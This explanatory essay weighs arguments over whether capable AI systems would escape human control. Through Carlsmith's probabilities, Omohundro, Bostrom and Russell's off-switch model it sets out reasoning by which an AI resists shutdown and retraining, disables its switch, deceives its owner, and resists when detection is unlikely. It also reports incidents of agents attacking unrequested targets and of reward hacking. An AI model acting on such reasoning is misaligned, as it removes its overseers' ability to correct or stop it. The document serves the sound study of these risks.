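# Would a capable AI system try to escape human control? The arguments that capability alone does not create existential risk

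## What it would take for an AI system to escape human control

An AI system escapes human control when it acts against or outside its operators' instructions and they cannot stop or correct it. Many researchers fear that very capable systems will do this, and that it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. A forecast of technical progress is not enough to support that fear, because even a system that can do almost anything would endanger humanity only if other conditions also held.

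*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) traces the worry about losing control of AI to Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from people. The worry revived in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, resigned and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thought the chance was even higher. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), citing the speed of recent progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

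The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on which more than 100 independent experts advised, lists three requirements for a loss of control. AI systems would need capabilities that could seriously undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise separates what systems could do to undermine control from how often, and why, they do it.

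Any of these conditions can be present without the others. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software but has only ever followed instructions has the ability but lacks the reason. A misaligned system is not necessarily dangerous either. Misalignment is a mismatch between a system's goals or behaviour and what its developers or users intend, so a chatbot that pads its answers because human raters liked long ones is misaligned. Amodei distinguishes between the conditions when he discusses the OpenAI incident. He says the damage was minimal, but he fears a swarm with greater capabilities and a similar level of misalignment.

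Capability also differs from power. Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it at a task. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, and it depends on access, resources and permission as well as capability. A simple control program that opens a dam's sluice gates has power over a whole valley, though it has almost no capability. A model that could plan better than any general staff has no power over an army whose officers never read its output. According to Veiga, the International AI Safety Report found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. That finding dates from February 2026, and Amodei says progress became drastically faster that summer.

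### How developers make a language model, and where a goal could enter

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. A language model has a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to assign a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Developers start with random weights and train the model on a large share of everything people have written. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would give the actual next word or fragment a higher probability. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, including a recipe, a proof, or a speech by a tyrant who refuses to give up power.

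A model could acquire a goal by learning to imitate people. People write while pursuing goals, and a model predicts their sentences better if its weights represent those goals. That doesn't show that the model pursues any goal itself. Learning to predict text enables it to portray a character determined to survive, but whether portraying a goal can amount to having one is disputed.

Developers then apply reinforcement learning, training that makes behaviour more frequent when it earns a higher score. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), describes the best-known version, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and developers adjust the model towards the one people prefer. For programming and mathematics, an automatic check, such as running tests on code, can replace the human judge. Developers also use reinforcement learning to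 improve a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers.

Training could give a model a goal that nobody chose. The developers choose the score, and training acts only on that score. On coding tasks, a model that tends to do what the programmer wanted will score the same as one that tends to make the tests pass, until a case arises in which the two differ. Sometimes the difference shows at once as reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the field, cites two warnings about current training methods. Bengio and colleagues discuss how maximising reward could produce misaligned agency. Cotra argued in 2022 that, without specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI would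 probably lead to a loss of control.

Turning a language model into an agent takes mostly ordinary software. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards completing a task. A surrounding program passes what the model writes to a command line or a web browser, returns the result, and asks for the next step. The user's instruction supplies the goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps to reach another. Most of an agent's work consists of pursuing instrumental goals. For example, to repair a website it must first log in to the server, and to log in it needs a password. If it takes a password that nobody meant it to have, it has gone beyond its instructions, and it can do this without having any final goal other than the user's.

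### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the case for worry into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, based on models of the world that represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining power over people.

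| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: building such systems becomes feasible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
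| Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

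The two 40% estimates lower the total most. Carlsmith was torn on alignment difficulty. Machine learning searches for systems that do well on some measure of behaviour, and developers neither directly control nor understand the objectives of the systems it finds. But he thought that training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems before release. On disempowerment, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less than the end of human self-government. To get and keep power, a system needs computing hardware and money, it has to hack through the defences of its own day, and it must stay hidden from people who are looking for it. A system that outperforms the best individual may still not outperform large organisations that have good technology, possibly including AI systems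 that work properly.

Changing the probability of just one or two premises can change the total considerably. Someone who accepts every other figure but gives alignment difficulty only 10% gets a total of about 1.3%. Someone who thinks events since 2021 have settled the premises about possibility and incentives, and sets both at 100%, gets about 10%, even with the same expectations about what the systems would do. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

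Carlsmith advises treating his probabilities as very tentative. People may treat the premises as more independent than they are, because it is hard to imagine properly that the earlier ones have come true. People also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list tends to produce a smaller product. Amodei raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the odds are not fixed like those of a dice throw, and that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. This seems right, but Carlsmith's figures already include a guess about such choices. He gives a 35% chance of avoiding large-scale power-seeking, partly because he expects smaller failures to happen first and thinks people may respond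 to them.

### Two premises and the ways to survive them

Cappelen and colleagues work with a shorter argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover AI systems that rule politically but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

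The authors then ask how humanity might survive, and sort the answers into four "survival stories", each of which makes one of the premises false:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
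- Oversight: extremely powerful systems with destructive goals exist, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They see a problem with each. Talent and money keep pushing capabilities upwards. A ban has to hold among rivals who would each gain by breaking it. Powerful systems would compete with people for resources and control. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, because small risks add up. Shutdown resistance, which is behaviour that prevents or delays a system from being switched off, would directly undermine that oversight.

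Humanity perishes only if all four stories fail, so the arithmetic resembles Carlsmith's. If each story has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that the list may be incomplete, because humanity might also survive if there were many superhuman systems and the aligned ones restrained the rest. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth story and agreed that their method gives an upper bound on the probability of destruction. Carlsmith regards his figure as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause catastrophe in ways his premises leave out. The two estimates are also hard to compare because Cappelen and colleagues' covers a few thousand years and Carlsmith's covers five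 decades.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc disputes the inference that a powerful AI system would destroy humanity. Nation-states have long-term goals that favour some people over others, and they come into serious conflict, but this alone is not a strong reason to expect them to wipe humanity out. Anyone who predicts destruction therefore needs to explain the mechanism. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because they are roughly equal in strength, whereas humanity could hardly deter systems vastly stronger than itself. Their reply weakens the analogy, but the lack of a deterrent matters only if the system has some reason to attack, and the main positions in the dispute differ on whether it would.

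The classic argument for alarm combines two premises. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal.

Those who hold that intelligence brings no drive to survive or dominate can grant that AI will become extremely powerful but deny that it will therefore destroy humanity. This is a modest version of the alignment story, which Cappelen and colleagues call "AI indifference". The systems need not share human morals, as long as they have no goal that destroying humanity would serve. Those who hold that a language model has no self to protect also deny that destruction follows, because they think there is nobody there for survival to matter to.

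The view that general intelligence requires a theory nobody yet has is a survival story of the kind Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau. It denies that AI will become extremely powerful on the present path, and it requires no claim about AI's motives. However, they count a technical plateau only if it also rules out systems that terrorists could use to destroy humanity. The theory would also have to remain undiscovered throughout the period they consider, so a delay of some decades would not be enough.

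The view that danger depends on the power people hand over is harder to classify because "powerful" can mean two things. Cappelen and colleagues apply the word to systems with the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. In that sense, a defender of the view can accept that powerful systems will be built and still deny that they will destroy anyone, since capabilities threaten nobody until people supply the access and authority. If "powerful" instead means having power in the world, the same defender will say that AI becomes powerful only where people make it so. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a related argument in formal steps. The argument starts from the premise that AI poses an existential risk only if humans are frail in certain ways, so reducing the relevant frailty reduces the risk. Its second premise is that society has other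 reasons to reduce that frailty, and it concludes that there is little need to devote significant resources to AI takeover scenarios. This final step is the weakest, and the paper concedes that it is open to debate. Even if a catastrophe requires human frailty, people might not be able to remove that frailty in time, and then a great deal would depend on how the systems tend to behave.

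## The case that capable systems would seek power whatever their goals

Some researchers argue that almost any goal would give a very capable system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, so they think they can predict this behavior without knowing its goal. They expect this to bring the system, sooner or later, into conflict with people who want to correct it or who need the same resources. The argument doesn't assume that the system hates anyone, is conscious, or has an instinct to survive. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, published it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave it its standard form in 2012. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated it with a robot that fetches coffee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend a version of it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone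 Dies*.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The abstract in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that harmless goals are not enough to make an AI system harmless. Omohundro expects advanced systems of any design to have certain drives, which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro says that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He calls a system intelligent if it pursues some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, whether it uses neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

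Audiences objected that Omohundro was treating machines like people, or that his point applied only to creatures that had evolved. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he replied that the logic covers anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and committees. For example, a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thinks they hardly matter for real systems.

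The argument requires the system to pursue its goal fairly consistently, and Omohundro's reason for expecting this comes from economics. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They will pay for each journey because it looks like an improvement, and end up where they started with less money. A rival who notices the pattern can profit from it. Markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that rivals exploit, but a system able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro expects such a system to eventually act as if it maximised a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how desirable it is.

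Bostrom is less sure about that last step. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) notes that an agent that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit it, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent and saves some effort. The pressure towards a single consistent goal therefore depends on the agent's circumstances as well as its intelligence.

### Bostrom's two theses

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine's intelligence does not determine its final goals, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily be good. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a search for good plans can serve any end. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (Russell, 2019) illustrates the point with a self-driving car. Making the car a better driver will not cause it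 to start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

Bostrom's thesis is about skill at planning, which is narrower than rationality. He can therefore grant that a fully rational being would see how pointless it is to spend eternity counting grains of sand. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, but a machine might plan very well without the ability to understand them.

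This is a claim about what is possible. It doesn't address how likely any combination of intelligence and goal is, or whether developers could give a system a goal of their choice. Bostrom also guessed that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human values. He made that guess before developers began training large models on human writing. It now looks less certain, because that training gives a model a great deal of information about what people value.

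The prediction about behaviour comes from instrumental convergence, which Bostrom states as a likelihood for many intelligent agents in a wide range of situations. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### How an unrelated goal leads to survival and resources

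A system's only final goal could be to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. That goal includes nothing about the system itself, people or the wider world.

**Survival.** If someone switches the system off tomorrow, fewer digits will exist. The system will therefore favor plans in which it keeps running, even if it places no value on its own existence. Its survival would stop mattering if an identical copy could carry on the work, and Bostrom suggests that for software, preserving the goal may matter more than preserving any one body. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro expects systems to make copies and spread them out, so that losing one matters less. Each copy would still usually protect itself, because it could be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

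**Keeping its goal.** Suppose the developers decide to retrain the system to look for prime numbers. Once retrained, the system would not object, but beforehand it would judge the change by its present goal. By that standard the change is a disaster, so the system has a reason to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would matter a great deal in practice. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of their book's online supplement, says that even in the most optimistic case developers should expect to get a system's goals wrong at first and to correct them repeatedly, which a smart system would not allow by default. Bostrom lists some cases in which an agent might change its own final goals. For instance, it might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify the change, because nobody would otherwise make a deal with it.

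**Better thinking.** A faster algorithm lets a system calculate more digits on the same hardware, and the benefit lasts as long as the system runs. Omohundro thinks the drive to self-improve is so strong that trying to prevent it is hopeless. Bostrom again has reservations, since thinking takes time and energy, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. An agent's need for intelligence can also shrink, as with the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock for life.

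**Resources.** Calculation requires computers, which need electricity, materials and space. Money can buy all of these, and even the chess robot could use it for books and tutors. People often accumulate wealth for status, but Bostrom argues that a machine with no rivals could still have uses for more resources. His example is an agent that has to make only 32 paperclips. Afterwards, it can recount them to be slightly more certain that there are 32, then build better instruments and check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will continue as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. If each check has a fixed downside, however small, the agent eventually stops. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to gain and use resources, or that have equally powerful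 competitors.

The argument doesn't require the system to behave badly from the start. The pi calculator will cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits. Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity. On this view, a long record of good conduct shows that conditions have favoured good conduct, so it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

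### Russell's coffee robot, with numbers

Russell's version of the argument leaves out superintelligence. In an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he describes a simple mathematical model of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in the model might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best strategy for fetching the coffee includes pressing that button, however unlikely the human is to switch the robot off. Russell adds that this involves "no hatred, no desire for power", only the desire to fetch the coffee.

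In a milder variant, the robot can disable its own off-switch, but doing so takes time and effort. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1, disabling the switch subtracts 0.02, and there is a 0.10 chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. These figures are illustrative and are not Russell's.

- Leaving the switch alone: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90
- Disabling the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

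A robot that maximises its expected score disables the switch and gains 0.08, even though its calculation includes no fear of death. This result depends on the penalty for disabling the switch. If the chance of being switched off were only 0.01, leaving the switch alone would yield an expected score of 0.99, and the robot would do that instead. Russell could say "however small" because pressing the button in his model carries no penalty.

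Now suppose the designers make the robot care about being correctable, by subtracting an amount *c* from its score if it tampers with the switch. Disabling then yields 0.98 − *c*. The two options are equal when *c* is 0.08, and above that value the robot leaves the switch alone. How large the penalty has to be depends on what is at stake:

| Value of the task | Chance of being switched off | Score if it leaves the switch | Score if it disables the switch, before any penalty | Penalty must exceed |
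|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | no penalty needed |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 90 | 99.98 | 9.98 |

A modest penalty for touching the switch is therefore enough for an errand like fetching coffee. This gives some support to Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who answered Russell that designers would obviously include such safeguards. But a penalty that suits coffee would be far too small for a task worth a hundred times as much. It also covers only the action the designers anticipated. A robot penalized for touching the switch could still lock the door behind it, or tell its owner that everything is going well. Richard Mallah, who also took part in the exchange, said that there are too many such caveats to write each one into the objective. Omohundro similarly argues that a system given a revulsion to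 changing its own code could build a second program and make the changes there.

The designers could instead give the robot credit for a delivery it misses because someone switched it off. In the example, any credit above 0.80 makes it leave the switch alone. If the credit is more than 1, the robot does better by being switched off than by bringing the coffee, so it has a reason to provoke its owner. With a credit of exactly 1, the robot does equally well either way, but then it has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks.

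Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. In a set of lecture slides, he proposes a robot that is uncertain about what people prefer and treats their behaviour as evidence. If its owner reaches for the switch, that suggests the coffee may be unwelcome. Suppose that in those cases the robot expects delivery to be worth only *v* instead of 1. Disabling the switch then yields 0.88 + 0.10*v*, which beats 0.90 only if *v* is above 0.2. A robot that responds to its owner's intervention by lowering *v* below 0.2 will leave the switch alone without any penalty. Russell's claim that intelligent machines would resist their owners is therefore limited to machines that pursue a fixed objective from which people have left something out, though he thinks the field routinely builds such machines.

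### Why greater capability would make matters worse

The coffee robot knows it has a switch, understands what the switch does, and can reliably disable it. A weak system might fail at any of these. Bostrom says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, and it is also more likely to find a plan that works.

Using the same figures, let *s* be the chance that an attempt to disable the switch succeeds, and suppose that a failed attempt leaves the robot no worse off apart from the 0.02. Trying then yields 0.88 + 0.10*s*, which is better than 0.90 only if *s* is above 0.2. A robot that would succeed one time in ten therefore leaves the switch alone, while a robot with the same goal and enough skill to exceed 0.2 tries to disable it. If people always notice a failed attempt and switch the robot off for it, *s* has to be above 0.92 for trying to be the better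 choice.

Carl Shulman applies similar reasoning to conflict between AI and humanity. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010), he argues that a system that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of it, is less dangerous than Omohundro's analysis suggests. Such a system is less likely to win, so it has less reason to fight when it could cooperate. This is reassuring about systems of middling ability, but it also implies that the danger grows as the chance of winning rises, even if the system's goals stay the same.

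The position is hard to test because its holders expect a weak system to behave much the same whether its goal is dangerous or safe. Good behaviour in today's models therefore can't count heavily against the position, but its holders need some other evidence that a system has a dangerous goal.

A system that understands people better should be less likely to misread their instructions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell answers that it may understand them perfectly well but will ignore them when choosing a plan if its objective leaves them out. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*. They reject the idea that a machine would wipe out humanity because it misunderstood an order or wanted revenge for unpaid work. They expect a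 superintelligent system to know exactly what its operators meant and to be indifferent to it.

Omohundro and Russell also have little faith in containment. Omohundro says an intelligent system will treat a barrier between itself and its goal as one more problem to solve. Russell thinks people could no more switch off a superintelligent machine than they could beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, just by putting stones on the right squares. Both remarks are about systems far beyond human ability, so they are little evidence of how well barriers would hold against weaker ones.

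### Why developers would build goal-directed systems anyway

A program that answers one question and then waits for the next has little use for an instrumental goal, which might seem a reason to build only tools of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to move away from such programs because, they argue in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, a system that takes no initiative is less useful. Someone who uses a tool for a large project still has to plan the work, notice when a step has failed and decide what to try next. An agent takes over that work, so people will prefer it. They say that when models have turned out somewhat lazy, companies have retrained them to push harder. Developing a new medical treatment requires much more initiative than answering questions about medicine, and they expect companies to train for that too. The forecast that developers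 would turn such programs into agents has held up well, since developers now routinely run language models in loops with tools.

The more contested step is from doing long tasks to wanting things. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards a certain kind of outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers understood its code well enough to be sure it had no passion for chess, but whatever Kasparov played, it found moves that led towards a win.

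*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that being good at chess and wanting to win are more or less the same thing. A player that can win however its opponent moves can steer the board towards checkmate, as though checkmate were its goal. The same is true of longer tasks. An agent that has to get a factory running will meet late deliveries and broken machines that nobody could have listed in advance, and it will succeed only if it keeps steering events back towards a running factory. If that is right, developers cannot train for success at long tasks without also training for this kind of wanting.

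This argument is persuasive up to a point, but an AI that persists when a delivery is late need not persist when an operator orders it to stop. A good building contractor works around bad weather but still stops when the client cancels the job. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI which only ever served as an extension of its user's will is possible in theory, but they doubt that developers could make one, because training doesn't give developers fine control over how a model behaves. They cite Grok, xAI's chatbot, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The incident shows how crude such instructions can be, but it is weaker evidence that a long effort to train a model to stop when told would fail.

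A more modest hope is to build systems that do just enough and then stop. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many people who seem lazy would get more if they had an easy way to do it. They also doubt that laziness would last in a very capable machine. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they imagine someone who hates work and sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind to do it all. A system whose only goal was to finish its task might likewise find it as easy to build such a mind as to do the task itself, and the new mind would not share its laziness. This argument applies only to systems that can easily build a capable successor.

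## The case that intelligence brings no drive to survive or dominate

Animals try to survive, and some fight for rank, because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so. AI systems have no such ancestors. Some scientists and philosophers conclude that a machine could become far more intelligent than any person without caring whether it survives or who is in charge. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this case in 2019 in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Maarten Boudry have since defended versions of it.

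### Where animals got their drives

Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence lets an animal or a machine learn things and use them to reach a goal, but doesn't supply the goal. In animals, natural selection supplied it by making survival an instinct, and intelligence spread because it helped with survival, as horns and claws did. An engineer can build intelligence without that instinct. Zador and LeCun think people overlook this because humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence was the key to social dominance.

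In a 2022 letter, Pinker starts from the idea that behaviour is intelligent only relative to a goal. A basketball strategy is intelligent if the team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose. Skill doesn't determine which goal the team has, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. Natural selection gave people a mixture of goals, including comfort, curiosity, power, status and the well-being of those they love. Pinker also predicted that AI would yield only "better and better gadgets", each good at its own job. General-purpose models have made that forecast look doubtful, but his argument about goals doesn't depend on it.

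So far this agrees with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from which he concluded that a highly intelligent machine need not be good. Zador, LeCun and Pinker conclude that it need not want power. Both conclusions can be true, and the disagreement is about instrumental goals.

Zador and LeCun also offer evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Pinker has made a similar point, citing women as an advanced form of intelligence without the urge to conquer.

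These examples are decent evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but not that it can exist without a drive to survive, since all of these animals try to stay alive. Boudry, who quotes Pinker's remark in an essay for Human Progress, concedes in a footnote that women too have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let others tamper with their goals. Those two traits would be enough to make an AI system resist shutdown and retraining.

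### Self-preservation as a design choice

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says he thinks the word "goal" misleads people, and he distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures from the targets of programs. An evolved creature has a sense of self and drives that it can't bargain away, and these persist across situations, whereas a program has a narrow target that applies in one context. A chess engine looks for the strongest move, but it doesn't resist when its user shuts it down just before checkmate.

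On this view, engineers decide whether a machine protects itself. Boudry recommends giving a system goals that apply only while it is running and that further instructions always override. He would consider setting the system's reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown or reprogramming. He would also drop Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence.

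His clearest example is a missile. In replies to readers of the Human Progress newsletter, he rejects the suggestion that a missile is self-preserving until it explodes. He says it carries out a strategy of getting as close to the target as possible and then detonating, and nothing in it would resist if an operator overrode the original instruction.

The missile shows that a machine can act skilfully without having survival as a final goal, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such a goal. A missile that dodges interceptors protects itself until its mission requires it to destroy itself, just as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. It obeys a recall order only if its designers have built in a way to recall it, which they can do because they write its guidance program. The developers of a language model instead adjust its weights until its behaviour scores well, so they can't simply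 write in Boudry's clause and know that the model has adopted it.

The zero-reward clause also works only if somebody notices the resistance. Suppose it applies to the coffee robot, which scores 0.90 on average if it accepts a 10% chance of being switched off. Suppose also that resisting always succeeds unless the operators catch it, and does not otherwise lower the robot's score. If they catch it with probability *d*, the robot scores 1 − *d* on average by resisting, which is more than 0.90 whenever *d* is below 10%. A system that maximises its expected score would therefore obey the clause only where its operators were likely enough to catch it resisting.

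### The exchange between LeCun, Russell, Bengio and Zador

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, where it started the argument reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter, Elliot Olds, argued that an AI system with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would end the earnings. Russell followed with his example of a coffee robot, which disables a human although it has no survival instinct. LeCun replied with five points.

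He began by saying that the robot loses its interest in survival once it has delivered the coffee, so anyone can then turn it off. Nobody in the thread answered this directly. The point holds for errands with a definite end, but Olds's trader never reaches an end, and a system that keeps checking its work, like Bostrom's paperclip counter, might not either. Even the coffee robot has a reason to resist being turned off during the errand, when its owner might want to stop it.

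LeCun then said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared safeguards to brakes, which manufacturers fit because cars without them would kill people. Russell answered that developers build machines with incomplete objectives all the time, such as social media systems that maximise clicks. Richard Mallah added that there is strong economic pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough. The comparison with brakes also assumes that designers can foresee the danger. Every carmaker knows that drivers need to stop, but the dangerous gaps in an objective are the ones nobody has thought of.

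LeCun's third point was meant to deal with those gaps. He argued that developers could add new terms to an objective as problems appeared, much as parents teach children and governments pass laws. He expected this to be easier with machines, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own case, because Facebook had still given the wrong objective to a platform that was not especially clever but reached billions of people for hours a day. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, because the company had dealt with the bad side effects after they emerged.

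The Facebook story supports both sides up to a point, because it involved a serious mistake and a repair. But the repair was possible because the software had no means of interfering with the engineers who changed it, so the story isn't evidence of whether a more capable system would allow the same repair. LeCun came close to this point when he said he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update objectives. He thought they might differ over the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

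LeCun also argued that people could stop a machine that did become dangerous. Even a super-intelligent machine could be physically attacked, he said, just as a virus can kill a person without being clever. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador likewise suggested robots whose sole purpose was to protect people from other robots. Russell called this "frankly terrifying". Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, thought Russell was worried that the protectors would carry weapons and might have misaligned objectives of their own. LeCun compared them to a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems only. He also suggested using powerful AI systems to set the objectives of others. Bengio objected that, in his field's experience, networks that judge other networks tend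 to be biased.

Zador separately objected that killing people would hardly ever be the best plan. A robot of limited power would be taking a considerable risk, because people would retaliate. An all-powerful robot would have many alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off-switch. He compared Russell's robot to someone who has to find two numbers that add up to 4 and picks 642 and −638. This is a reasonable objection to stories of extermination, but a much weaker answer to the fear of losing control. As Russell pointed out, a robot that nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

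LeCun also said that existential threats have to be designed as such. Russell answered that nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades ago and outwitted the people who wanted to limit it. This is a fair example of enormous harm without a plan to cause it, but a weaker analogy for a machine that acquires a motive of its own, since the companies consisted of people who wanted the profits.

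Late in the exchange, LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said developers trained a system in advance, and it then did its job without regard to the objective. He knew of no good design for a machine that could devise new strategies in the real world. That was a fair description in 2019, before developers turned language models into agents.

Bengio thought the question came down to whether people could handle misalignment. He found it reasonable to hope they could but was not certain. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If failure meant extinction, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would mean about eight million expected deaths, so people could agree on the odds and still disagree about how much to worry. Bengio was also concerned that someone might release a dangerous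 system out of greed or stupidity. He warned that as companies, governments and perhaps AI systems grow more powerful, they can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and do more damage as a result. This is a problem for LeCun's plan to correct mistakes as they appear, which requires the early mistakes to be small enough to survive.

The evolutionary argument thus rules out one source of a survival drive, but not the instrumental one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a form of it strong enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity.

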